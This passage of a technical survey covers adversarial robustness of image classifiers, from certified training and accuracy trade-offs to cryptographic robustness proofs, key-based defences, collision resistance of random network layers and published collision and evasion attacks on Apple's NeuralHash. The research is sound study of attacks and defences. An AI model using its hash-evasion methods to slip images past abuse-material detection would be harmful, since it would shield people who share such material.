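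Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, much as randomised smoothing averages a classifier's output over random changes to the input. This removes jumps in the loss and fills in shallow local minima. With ordinary gradients, IBP reached 91.2% certified accuracy, ahead of DeepPoly (mathematically the same as CROWN) at 90.0%. With the averaged loss, DeepPoly was ahead, at 91.9% to IBP's 90.5%. On one small network, random changes of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but changes ten times as large flattened the loss so much that the real minimum vanished too.

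A rough loss explains why tight methods trained badly, but fixing it gains less than one point over plain IBP, and certified training still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. A certified CIFAR-10 model from 2020 on the RobustBench list has 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255 but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Later methods combine IBP with adversarial training to lose less ordinary accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that a single pair of ordinary and certified accuracies can still be misleading, because each method has settings that trade one for the other.

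### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Budget | Mean accuracy of the robust models on unaltered images | Mean loss compared with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
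| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. The averages also include old models. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean accuracy of 62.6% on unaltered images, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024.

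In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which the gap can never be closed. Each input belongs to class 1 or −1. Its first value equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has, say, 10,000 weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class. One weak value barely helps predict the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

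An attacker who can move every value by 0.06 can make the weak values of class 1 look exactly like those of class −1. The average is then nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first value is still right 95% of the time, since moving 1 to 0.94 does not change its sign.

No classifier for this data can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack. Consider an input whose first value is −1 and whose weak values lean towards 1. It may be an unaltered input from class 1 with a misleading first value, or an attacked input from class −1. The two look identical, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, and the attacked kind is 19 times as common. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

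Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in several image collections. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the 8/255 usually set as the limit on an attacker's change to each value. An attacker within that limit cannot turn one of these images into another from a different class. A classifier that gave each image the label of the nearest training image would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on the training set, and it could have a modest Lipschitz constant near those images.

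Such a classifier does badly on new photographs, so its existence does not show how to learn a good one. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods, which either fail to make the function smooth near the data or make it smooth but generalise poorly.

Results on the RobustBench leaderboard give some support to this view. Two models share the WideResNet-70-16 design, but one was trained with a million synthetic images and the other with 50 million. The second is more accurate both on unaltered images (93.25% compared with 88.54%) and under attack (70.69% compared with 64.20%). Their training also differed in other ways, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. If the trade-off were inherent in photographs, the two accuracies could not keep rising together indefinitely, but both are still well below their limits. Robust models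 may still lose some accuracy in any case, because they cannot use the unstable patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to be predictive.

### Smooth functions need more weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more weights than just fitting it. Suppose that there are n training examples, that each input has d values and is scaled to a length of about 1, and that the network has p weights. If the network fits the examples closely, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

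```
L  ≥  √( n d / p )
```

About n weights are enough to fit n examples. With p = n, the formula gives an L of at least √d, so moving the input by only 1/√d of its length may change the answer, the same ratio as in the attack on random networks. To bring L down to a constant, the network needs about n × d weights, d times as many as it needs to fit the examples.

A single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data, is very unlikely to fit the noise in n labels. When the input dimension d is large, the function's values at random inputs nearly all lie within about L/√d of their average, so the probability of a fit is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the noise by luck.

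CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the theorem suggests that a smooth fit needs about 154 million weights, compared with about 50,000 for a fit that doesn't have to be smooth. But the relevant d may be the number of directions in which the images really vary. If each class varies in about ten directions, as one measure used by Salvatore and colleagues suggests, half a million weights might be enough.

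The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. Nobody has shown that photographs do.
- The labels contain some randomness that the inputs do not determine, and the network fits the training labels more closely than that randomness should allow. A network that stops before it memorises the noise escapes the theorem, like the one that Nakkiran stopped after a single pass.
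- The weights have a limited size, and the function changes gradually as they change. Without this condition, a single weight with enormous precision could encode all the labels.
- L is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions far from any data, where steepness may not matter.

It also gives only a minimum, so a large network can still be fragile, as were those trained by gradient descent on the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. But experience agrees that robustness takes a larger network. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training fails at some small network sizes where ordinary training still works, and that robust accuracy keeps rising with size after ordinary accuracy has levelled off.

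### Smoothness and the two senses of robustness

For information-theoretic robustness, smoothness in the input is nearly the goal itself. If the output changes slowly enough compared with the margin, no change within the budget is harmful, and knowing the gradient doesn't help an attacker. The obstacle to this kind of robustness is that the worst-case loss can be rough in the weights. As the weights change, it can have jumps that the ordinary loss lacks, and the experiments on certified training show that these jumps alone can keep gradient descent from reaching better weights.

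Smoothness reduces computational robustness because it makes the remaining errors easier to find. When Xie and colleagues used the smooth slope instead of ReLU's in a one-step attack, the attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.9% instead of 16.9%. Training for stability reduces the number of errors but doesn't make the remaining ones harder to find. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labels about a fifth of the test images correctly until AutoAttack, a standard program, automatically finds changes that make it mislabel them.

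## Can adversarial examples be made too hard to find?

A designer could try to make finding a classifier's errors as hard as solving a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, instead of removing the errors. Gradient masking came with no guarantee that errors would be this hard to find, but Garg and colleagues proved such a guarantee for their artificial task by attaching digital signatures to the inputs.

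### The challenger and the attacker

Garg and colleagues define computational robustness through a game, as cryptographers do for encryption:

1. A challenger draws training examples at random and trains a classifier on them.
2. The challenger draws one more input, x, and gives it to the attacker together with its correct label, y.
3. The attacker can query the classifier and draw further examples, and then returns an input x′.

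The attacker wins if x′ is within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives it a label other than y. The budget limits the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between x and x′. The classifier may also reject, rather than label, an input that shows signs of tampering. Rejecting an altered input counts as a success for the defender, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error, since otherwise the defender could win by rejecting everything.

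A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every efficient attacker wins the game with probability at most R plus a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. The same game measures information-theoretic robustness if the attacker has unlimited computing power. When training is efficient and examples are easy to generate, the challenger's part takes little computation, so anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than this bound allows.

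### Signing the inputs

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. SHA-256 appears to be one such function.

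Garg and colleagues start with any task and any accurate but fragile classifier for it. Their first idea is to change the task so that every input comes with a signature. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise returns the old classifier's label. An attacker who alters an input has to forge a signature for the new version. Changing only the signature doesn't help, because the old classifier still gives the input the same label.

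This version has two flaws. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but a learner is supposed to work from examples alone. (If the task could come with extra information, that information could include a perfect classifier.) Second, only someone with the signing key can generate new examples.

Creating a fresh pair of keys for every input fixes both flaws. Each input carries its own verification key, and anyone can generate examples. However, the attacker can now create another pair of keys, sign the altered picture and swap the verification key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the verification key in an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over a longer string so that a reader can recover it even if a certain fraction of the bits change. An input then has three parts:

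```
x              the original input
signature      valid for x under the fresh key
encoded key    the verification key, in an error-correcting code
```

For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 24,576 bits. Suppose the signature has 512 bits, the encoded key has another 24,576, and the code corrects errors in up to 10% of the encoded key's bits, or 2,457. An efficient attacker who can flip up to 2,457 bits anywhere in the input can neither change the key that the classifier reads nor forge a signature under it, so the attack can succeed only if the old classifier already mislabels the unaltered photograph.

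An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one fits the altered picture. If flipping 50 bits of the picture fools the old classifier, this attacker needs to flip at most 562 bits, less than a quarter of the budget.

Garg and colleagues proved the same in general. An efficient attacker with a budget proportional to n wins at most negligibly more often than the old classifier errs on unaltered inputs. An unlimited attacker wins at least as often as against the old classifier if its budget grows by the length of the signature. Garg and colleagues also applied the construction to a task for which no efficient learner can find a classifier that withstands unlimited attackers. On the resulting task, unlimited attackers almost always beat any efficiently learned classifier, but a computationally robust classifier exists.

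Like SHA-256, this classifier contains no secret. An attacker who reads all its weights still has to forge a signature.

### What the signature protects

A programmer writes the signature check and whoever produces the data adds the signatures, so none of this protection is learned. The old classifier is as fragile as before, and following its input gradient still leads to errors.

Ordinary photographs carry no signatures. A camera could sign every picture it takes, which would reveal later changes to the file. But if someone put a sticker on a road sign to fool a car, the car's camera would sign a picture of the altered sign.

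The budget is also less natural here than for ordinary images. A limit on pixel changes is meant to allow only changes that people would overlook, but nobody looks at the bits of an encoded key. An attacker who uploads a file could replace all of those bits. To prevent that, the classifier would need a list of trusted keys, and the defence would then be ordinary file authentication.

### A classifier that always answers

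Some systems must always give an answer, such as a car reading a traffic sign in real time. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task, with labels 0 and 1, in which the classifier always gives a label. Each input contains a message and a verification key, each encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature for the message if the label is 1, and a random, invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

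An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n bit flips, more than the attacker is allowed. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find one by exhaustive search and write it over a single copy. This raises the classifier's error rate from 0 to one half, the same as random guessing.

The label in this task is simply whether the signature is valid. Unlike the first construction, this one cannot protect an existing classifier.

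### Robustness of this kind needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that attackers with unlimited computation fool some classifier noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, and that new inputs are easy to generate. For any given input, one can write "x′ is within the budget and gets a wrong label" as a logical formula, and any values that make it true describe an adversarial example. The formula therefore has a solution noticeably more often than any efficient algorithm can find one.

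Garg and colleagues widened this gap by bundling many such formulas together. Nearly every bundle has a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one. These bundles are easy to compute, so they provide problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) that are hard on average, not just in rare cases.

A proof that some image classifier has this kind of gap would therefore prove that P does not equal NP, which no one has managed to do. Defenders can realistically hope only for a proof that relies on an unproved assumption, like the proofs cryptographers use.

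Garg and colleagues left open whether the gap would also yield one-way functions. One-way functions require a way to create a hard problem together with its solution, but the challenger in the game creates the problem without knowing an adversarial example.

### When the search is always easy

For some kinds of data, an efficient attacker can always find the errors. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves this for inputs made of n independent values, when the attacker is limited in how many values it may change. If a classifier is wrong on a constant fraction of such inputs, an efficient attacker can turn almost any input into an error by changing on the order of √n values.

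For example, suppose each input is 10,000 fair coin flips, and the classifier is wrong whenever there are more than 5,116 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, so changing about 117 tails (1.2% of the input) into heads produces an error.

In this example the attacker can easily see what to change, but the theorem covers errors in any pattern. In outline, the attacker goes through the values one at a time. For each one, the attacker fills in the remaining values at random many times to estimate how likely the finished input is to be an error, and replaces the current value if that raises the likelihood enough. This needs only queries and random samples, not the classifier's weights. The theorem holds even if the error rate shrinks slowly as inputs get longer.

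The attacker must also be able to check the true label of any input, because the model's output on x′ must be wrong for x′ itself and not only for x. For photographs, that could mean asking a person each time.

This result does not contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on everything it signs, so the parts of a signed input are far from independent. The pixels of a photograph are not independent either, so the theorem does not rule out computational robustness for images. It also does not cover attacks that change every pixel slightly, as most attacks on image classifiers do.

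### Hardness that hinders the learner

Computationally hard problems can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds tasks from generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string. No efficient program can distinguish the output of a good generator from truly random bits.

In their first task, a classifier has to tell such outputs from random strings. If the seed has n/2 bits and the output has n, at most 2^(n/2) of the 2^n possible strings are outputs, so a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. A classifier with unlimited computing power could therefore check whether any output lies near its input, and would be right even after large changes to that input. But no efficient classifier can do better than guessing, even on unaltered inputs.

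Their second task uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a trapdoor. The generator works with a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can efficiently recognise its outputs, but a learner who sees only examples cannot if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. The assumption is roughly that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing N's factors.

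Finally, Bubeck and colleagues added to each input one value that reveals the label. This makes the task trivial to learn, because a classifier only has to read that value. But an attacker who is allowed a small change can erase it, and any efficiently learned classifier then does no better than chance. The added value resembles the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, except that here no efficient learner can find a robust alternative.

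Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed a weakness in the second task in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. The primes let a classifier recognise exact outputs, but to recognise an output with a few flipped bits, it would have to try undoing every possible combination of flips. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million combinations of three flips and more than 10^23 combinations of ten, so the efficient classifier withstands only a handful of changes.

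Error-correcting codes solve this problem. Degwekar and colleagues also built a task of their own that assumes only that one-way functions exist. For inputs of m bits, there is an efficient classifier that withstands m/8 flipped bits. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, but no efficient learner can find a robust one. Another of their tasks assumes that learning with errors or a similar problem is hard. In that task, a learner can even learn to generate realistic new examples of each class but still cannot learn to classify them robustly.

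### Either robust learning or new cryptography

Tasks like these may be rare outside cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient learner can find it, one can build a one-way function from the task. If the task also has certain other properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They call this a win-win result because it gives either a robust classifier or new cryptography.

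They would be very surprised if classifying natural images produced cryptography. Their optimistic reading is that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn it, which researchers have not yet discovered.

The theorem only partly supports this reading. Under its definition, a task is hard to learn robustly only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so the theorem would not apply if each trained model required a different attack. Any polynomial running time also qualifies as efficient, including ones far too slow to use.

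The same doubt about natural images applies to computational robustness. Garg and colleagues proved the converse, that errors can be hard to find only if the task or the classifier contains problems that are hard on average. If photographs contain no such problems, a designer has to add them.

### Attacks that work on every defender

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a game without a perturbation budget. The attacker may submit any inputs that are hard to distinguish from natural ones, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. The paper proves that every classification task has at least one of a defence, a watermark (hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner identify it), and a transferable attack (a single method that fools every defender with limited resources). It also constructs a task with a transferable attack, using a form of encryption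 that allows computation on encrypted data.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, built a simpler attack from ordinary public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. Each natural input in their task contains a public key, the label, and an encrypted copy of the label. The task is trivial to learn because the input includes the unencrypted label.

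The attacker replaces the visible copy of the label with a random bit, but the encrypted copy is still the correct label. Every efficient defender then gets about half of the labels wrong. Defenders can't detect the mismatch without breaking the encryption, whereas in the task with signed inputs they can use the cryptography to detect tampering.

Gluch and colleagues also showed that if one side has quadratically more computing power than the other, every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either a transferable attack or a defence, so watermarks are not needed as a third option. Their proof treats small attackers and small defenders as strategies in a two-player game. One side must have a good mixture of strategies, and a mixture of only a few is nearly as good, so one larger program can carry it out. If the attackers have the good mixture, this program is the transferable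 attack. If the defenders have it, the program checks the published classifier by flagging inputs on which their outputs differ.

This is far less protection than a hash gives. Ignoring constant factors, a defender who spends 10^20 operations on training would be safe only from attackers with fewer than 10^10. One run of ResNet-50 takes several billion operations, so such an attacker could barely run the model. The constants are also weak. With one choice of settings, the defence guarantees only that either an attacker's error rate stays below about 25% or the share of flagged inputs changes by at least 0.00005. Detecting a change that small could take hundreds of millions of inputs. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the two options applies to photographs.

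The argument assumes that each input has only one correct label, but a request for text can have several correct answers. Gluch and colleagues built a task with many correct answers on which every fixed model up to a certain size is vulnerable. Each correct answer is also a harder question. The attacker keeps giving the model its own answers as new questions, encrypted to hide how hard they are, until the model fails. A defender who uses extra computation after seeing each question can withstand the attack, if several cryptographic assumptions hold.

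### Secret keys

The practical counterpart of these constructions is to give the defender a secret key. A long-standing principle of cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian et al., 2022) applied this principle to image classifiers.

The method trains a small network on each image to predict a pixel's colour from its position. A secret 64-bit key determines the network's starting weights and the order of the pixels in training. Training stops after ten passes through the image, and a classifier then labels the activations of the network's middle layer instead of the image. Even an attacker who knows everything else, including the classifier's weights, cannot compute the activations exactly without the key.

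Rusu and colleagues did not claim that the classifier was robust, and they tried hard to break it. Since an attacker without the key cannot run the defended model, they made adversarial examples on other models and tested whether these transferred. The table lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each image faced several kinds of attack:

| Model used to make the adversarial examples | Changes up to 8/255 per value | Changes up to a Euclidean length of 0.5 |
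|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| An ordinary network | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| Ten copies of the defence with other keys | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| One adversarially trained network | 39.2% | 71.9% |
| 23 models together, including those above | 37.0% | 68.4% |
| The defended classifier with a substitute for the secret step | 35.3% | 61.2% |

The last attack replaced the secret step with a new network, trained while the classifier's weights stayed fixed. The combined model labelled 95.35% of unaltered images correctly, more than the defended model did. A gradient attack reduced the combined model's accuracy to 0%, and many of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the defended model.

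The same attack broke Block Pixel Shuffle, an earlier defence that uses a secret key to rearrange the pixels within blocks of an image. The attack cut accuracy from 96.98% on unaltered images to 0% with either budget. The other attacks that Rusu and colleagues tried without the key had left accuracy at 69% with the Euclidean budget, so a defender who ran only those would have thought the defence fairly robust.

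Rusu and colleagues' defence kept at most 35.3% accuracy against changes of 8/255 per value. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model keeps 44%, even though its attackers know everything about it. The attackers in Rusu and colleagues' tests also could not query the defended model, though users of a public service could. The secret step roughly doubles the computation needed to run the classifier.

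A wrong key also reveals more here than with a good cipher, where it would produce nonsense. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, the classifier's accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% with the best key, compared with 10% for guessing. Like thermometer encoding, the secret step has to preserve what is in the picture, so an attacker can approximate it.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass the previous key-based defence and proposes a new one that is also practical for ImageNet. It reports high accuracy under attack, but the earlier results for Block Pixel Shuffle also looked good.

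### Which assumptions still hold

The signature construction needs one-way functions, and nobody has proved that they exist. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any values of a logical formula's variables make it true, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. The algorithm handles formulas whose clauses have three terms each. It takes 2^o(n) steps for n variables, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

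One-way functions may still exist, because 2^o(n) can grow faster than any polynomial. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gave conditions under which the hypothesis would imply one-way functions exist. That argument no longer works, but none of the constructions above rely on it.

The refutation does matter for exponentially hard one-way functions, which take about 2^(cn) steps to invert for n-bit inputs and some constant c. Garg and colleagues mention these functions as a source of very short signatures. Inverting a function is a satisfiability problem with roughly one variable for each gate in the circuit that computes it. If the number of gates is proportional to n, the new algorithm inverts the function in 2^o(n) steps, so the function cannot be exponentially hard. If there are n² gates, the algorithm is only guaranteed to finish in 2^o(n²) steps, which may be slower than trying all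 2^n inputs. Exponentially hard functions with larger circuits could therefore still exist.

For SHA-256, the formula would have well over 10,000 variables, because each of the 64 rounds includes several 32-bit additions. An algorithm would have to exploit the formula's structure extremely well to beat the 2^256 steps of a blind search.

Short signatures also do not require full exponential hardness. Suppose breaking a signature scheme with a security parameter of k bits takes 2^√k steps. If k is the fourth power of log n, an attack takes n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial, while the signature's length is still only a power of log n. If one-way functions resist only polynomial-time attackers, signatures can still be far shorter than the input, for example n^0.1 bits. The difference between what efficient and unlimited attackers can do would then shrink but not disappear.

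The other results depend on different assumptions. Anyone who could factor large numbers could break the generator that Bubeck and colleagues used, and a large quantum computer could factor them. Learning with errors is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the standard ways of computing on encrypted data also rely on lattices. An efficient algorithm for these lattice problems would undermine one of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks and the first transferable attack. The signed inputs would still work, because signatures can be built from any one-way function, including ones unrelated to lattices.

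## Can neural networks serve as hash functions?

Signed inputs and secret keys add ordinary cryptography to a network. More directly, the network itself might make collisions hard to find. There is some evidence that certain networks with random weights do this, but trained networks used as perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar outputs, have proved easy to manipulate.

### Collisions in a random layer

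Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, and Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, study a single layer with random weights. Its input x is a list of n values, each 1 or −1. The layer multiplies x by an m × n matrix A of random numbers, which gives m weighted sums. An activation function φ then turns each sum into 1 or −1:

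```
f(x) = φ(Ax)          α = m / n
```

The ratio α measures how much the layer compresses its input. If α is below 1, collisions (different inputs with the same output) must exist, as they do for SHA-256. The collision problem is to find a collision when everything about the function is public.

A collision in one layer is a collision in the whole network, because every later layer receives identical values. The restriction of inputs to 1 and −1 is essential. If they could be any real numbers and α were below 1, an attacker could always use simple linear algebra to find a direction in which to move x without changing any of the sums.

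The sums typically have a size of about 1, and the difficulty of finding collisions depends on what the activation does with them:

| Activation | Output for a weighted sum | Finding collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 if the sum is at least 0, otherwise −1 | Easy |
| Window | 1 if the sum is between −κ and κ, otherwise −1 | Easy if κ is small or very large, open in between |
| Square wave | Switches between 1 and −1 at regular intervals | Appears hard if α is large enough |
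| Random oscillation | Switches at K random points between −κ and κ | Appears hard if κ and K are large enough |

The sign function is easy to attack because it is flat on either side of zero. Two different inputs collide if all their weighted sums are positive, because every output is then 1. In 2026, Benedetti and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find colliding inputs for any activation that is constant above a threshold κ, provided that α is small and κ is well below 1/√α.

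The algorithm goes through the columns of A one at a time. Each column raises some sums and lowers others, depending on the matching input bit, and the algorithm picks the bit that best raises the lowest sums. To produce two inputs, it gives them opposite bits for the first block of columns and the same bits after that. It then raises the lower of the two inputs' sums in each row until all of them exceed κ.

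### The overlap gap property

This attack fails if the activation keeps switching between 1 and −1, because raising a sum no longer determines its output. The way the collisions are arranged suggests that other attacks fail too.

Each colliding pair of inputs counts as one solution, and the distance between two solutions is the share of bits in which they differ. In its simplest form, the overlap gap property means that no two solutions are a medium distance apart. The version for these networks rules out any group of several solutions, such as five, whose members are all a medium distance from one another.

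This defeats online algorithms, which see one column of A at a time and must fix the matching bits of both inputs before seeing the next. Suppose five random matrices share their first 95% of columns and have independent columns after that. An online algorithm gives the same first 95% of bits for all five. The remaining bits are unrelated, so about half of them differ, and the five answers are about 2.5% apart. If that distance lies in the gap, they cannot all be solutions. But an algorithm that solves one matrix with probability p would solve all five with probability at least p^5, so p must be tiny. (The proof needs the gap to hold across related matrices, which Benedetti and colleagues also established.)

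Similar arguments apply to stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when A changes slightly. If A gradually turns into an unrelated matrix, a stable algorithm's answer has to move a long way in small steps, so it would have to cross the gap. For many random search problems, the best known methods are stable or online.

A gap does not prove that a problem is hard. Random systems of linear equations can have gaps, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. It also finds which input bits determine a parity function that gradient descent cannot learn.

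### Hard cases and the open case

In 2025, Benedetti and colleagues calculated where the gap appears for the square wave. Their calculation relies partly on an educated guess about how the solutions are arranged, which they checked by exhaustive search on small networks. For a wave that switches sign every 0.6, they estimated that groups of five solutions show a gap once α reaches about 0.9. Approximate message passing, an algorithm from statistical physics that works well on related problems, found collisions only up to an α of about 0.15. This attack fails between 0.15 and 0.9, but the calculated gap gives no reason to expect a better attack to fail there.

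The 2026 paper replaced the regular wave with random switching points that differ for each output and are known to the attacker. For large enough κ and K, an online algorithm's chance of finding a collision shrinks exponentially as n grows. However, a real attacker has the whole matrix from the start, so has no reason to work online. Benedetti and colleagues have no such bound for message-passing, lattice-based or quantum attacks, and only conjecture that every efficient algorithm fails.

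These results cover collisions between inputs that differ in a fixed share of their bits. Collisions between nearly identical inputs might be easier to find. Encoding messages with an error-correcting code before they enter the network prevents such collisions, because any two different messages become strings that differ in many places. The code also lengthens the message, so the network has to compress enough to offset the added length.

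The window activation is the open case. If κ is small, the attacker can push every sum above it, and if κ is very large, nearly every output is 1. In between, for example at κ = 0.675 (where about half the outputs are 1) and α = 0.9, no known attack or hardness argument applies.

Even in the apparently hard cases, a random layer is less sensitive than SHA-256. If the input has 10,000 bits and the activation switches sign every 0.3, flipping one input bit changes about 5% of the outputs, and flipping 100 bits changes about 45%. Collision resistance may therefore not require the full avalanche effect. The layer would still be a poor classifier, since changing 1% of the input scrambles its output almost completely.

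### Hard to collide means hard to train

The 2025 paper also interprets the formula another way, with x as the weights of a single neuron and each row of A as one training example. The output is then the neuron's label for each example, and a collision is two different settings of the weights that give the same label as each other on every example.

On this reading, finding an x with a given output is the same as training the neuron to fit given labels. With an efficient training method, an attacker could choose random weights, compute the labels they produce, and train a second neuron on those labels. When there are fewer labels than weights, many settings of the weights usually fit, so the second neuron would probably have different weights from the first, giving the attacker a collision. This attack works in practice with approximate message passing for the sign activation at any α below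 about 1.1. So if a neuron of this type is collision resistant, no efficient method can train it, whether or not it uses gradients.

The square wave also resembles the zigzag that lets a small network compute parity. As the weights change, each sum crosses several points where the wave switches value, and the effects on the loss tend to cancel. So the activations that seem to make collisions hard to find probably also give gradient descent the least signal. This is an inference, because the two papers analyse collisions, not gradients.

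### NeuralHash

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise copies of known images after someone has resized or compressed them. In 2021, Apple proposed using one called NeuralHash to check photos on users' devices for known child sexual abuse material before they reached iCloud. It withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described its two steps in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. In the first step, an embedding network with 1.8 million weights turns a 360-by-360-pixel picture into a list of 128 numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture and different lists for different pictures.

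The second step, locality-sensitive hashing, uses 96 fixed hyperplanes, each of which divides the space of possible lists in two. Each bit of the 96-bit hash records which side of one hyperplane the picture's list is on. Similar lists are on the same side of most hyperplanes, so most bits of their hashes match.

These bits have no useful gradient, so Struppek and colleagues used the smoothly varying values computed just before the conversion to bits. To test whether they could force collisions, they hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for a database of banned images. They then altered each of 10,000 other photographs until its hash equalled the nearest hash in the database. In separate attacks, they tried only to change a photograph's hash.

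| Aim of the attack | Success rate | Average largest change to a pixel value (share of its range) | Average similarity to the original (1 = identical) | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a hash in the database | 90.81% | 16% | 0.965 | 1,190 |
| Change the hash | 100% | 0.2% | 0.9999 | 5 |
| Change the hash by altering few pixels | 98.21% | 41% | 0.9989 | 3,095 |

With an ideal 96-bit hash, matching any of the 20,580 hashes would take about 2^82 blind tries. The forced collisions often left patches of colour, some obvious but many hardly noticeable. Changing a photograph's hash required much smaller alterations. The first such attack stopped once one bit flipped, but even when Struppek and colleagues required more than half the bits to flip, it succeeded on every photograph, and the altered images had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals. The attack designed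 to change few pixels altered about 21 on average.

Attackers can also avoid a match without gradients. Flipping a photograph horizontally changed 29% of the hash bits on average, and anyone can undo the flip later.

Before NeuralHash, *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020) showed that tiny changes could force collisions between nearly every pair of images tested, including with hashes that involve no neural network. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) found that NeuralHash is approximately linear, which lets attackers manipulate its output without access to its internals.

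### Accidental collisions

If NeuralHash's 96 bits were balanced and independent, the first accidental collision should come after about 2^48 (280 trillion) pictures. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between photographs that look different, the first after about 70,000 hashes.

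They found no such collisions among photographs without people. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits equaled 1 in either less than 35% or more than 65% of images, and many pairs of bits were correlated, positively or negatively. Hashes of faces therefore vary far less than their length suggests. Apple reproduced these results, and NeuralHash is still on its devices.

Requiring hashes to be identical often misses real copies. In Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests, this requirement missed about 65% of the expected matches between near-identical faces. Accepting slightly different hashes would catch more copies but also produce more false matches.

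### Why similar pictures cannot have unrelated hashes

The avalanche effect would defeat the purpose of a perceptual hash, because a resized photograph would no longer match its original.

A useful hash must give different outputs for some nearly identical pictures. A series of changes, each too small to see, can turn any picture into any other. If none of these changes altered the hash, all pictures would have the same one.

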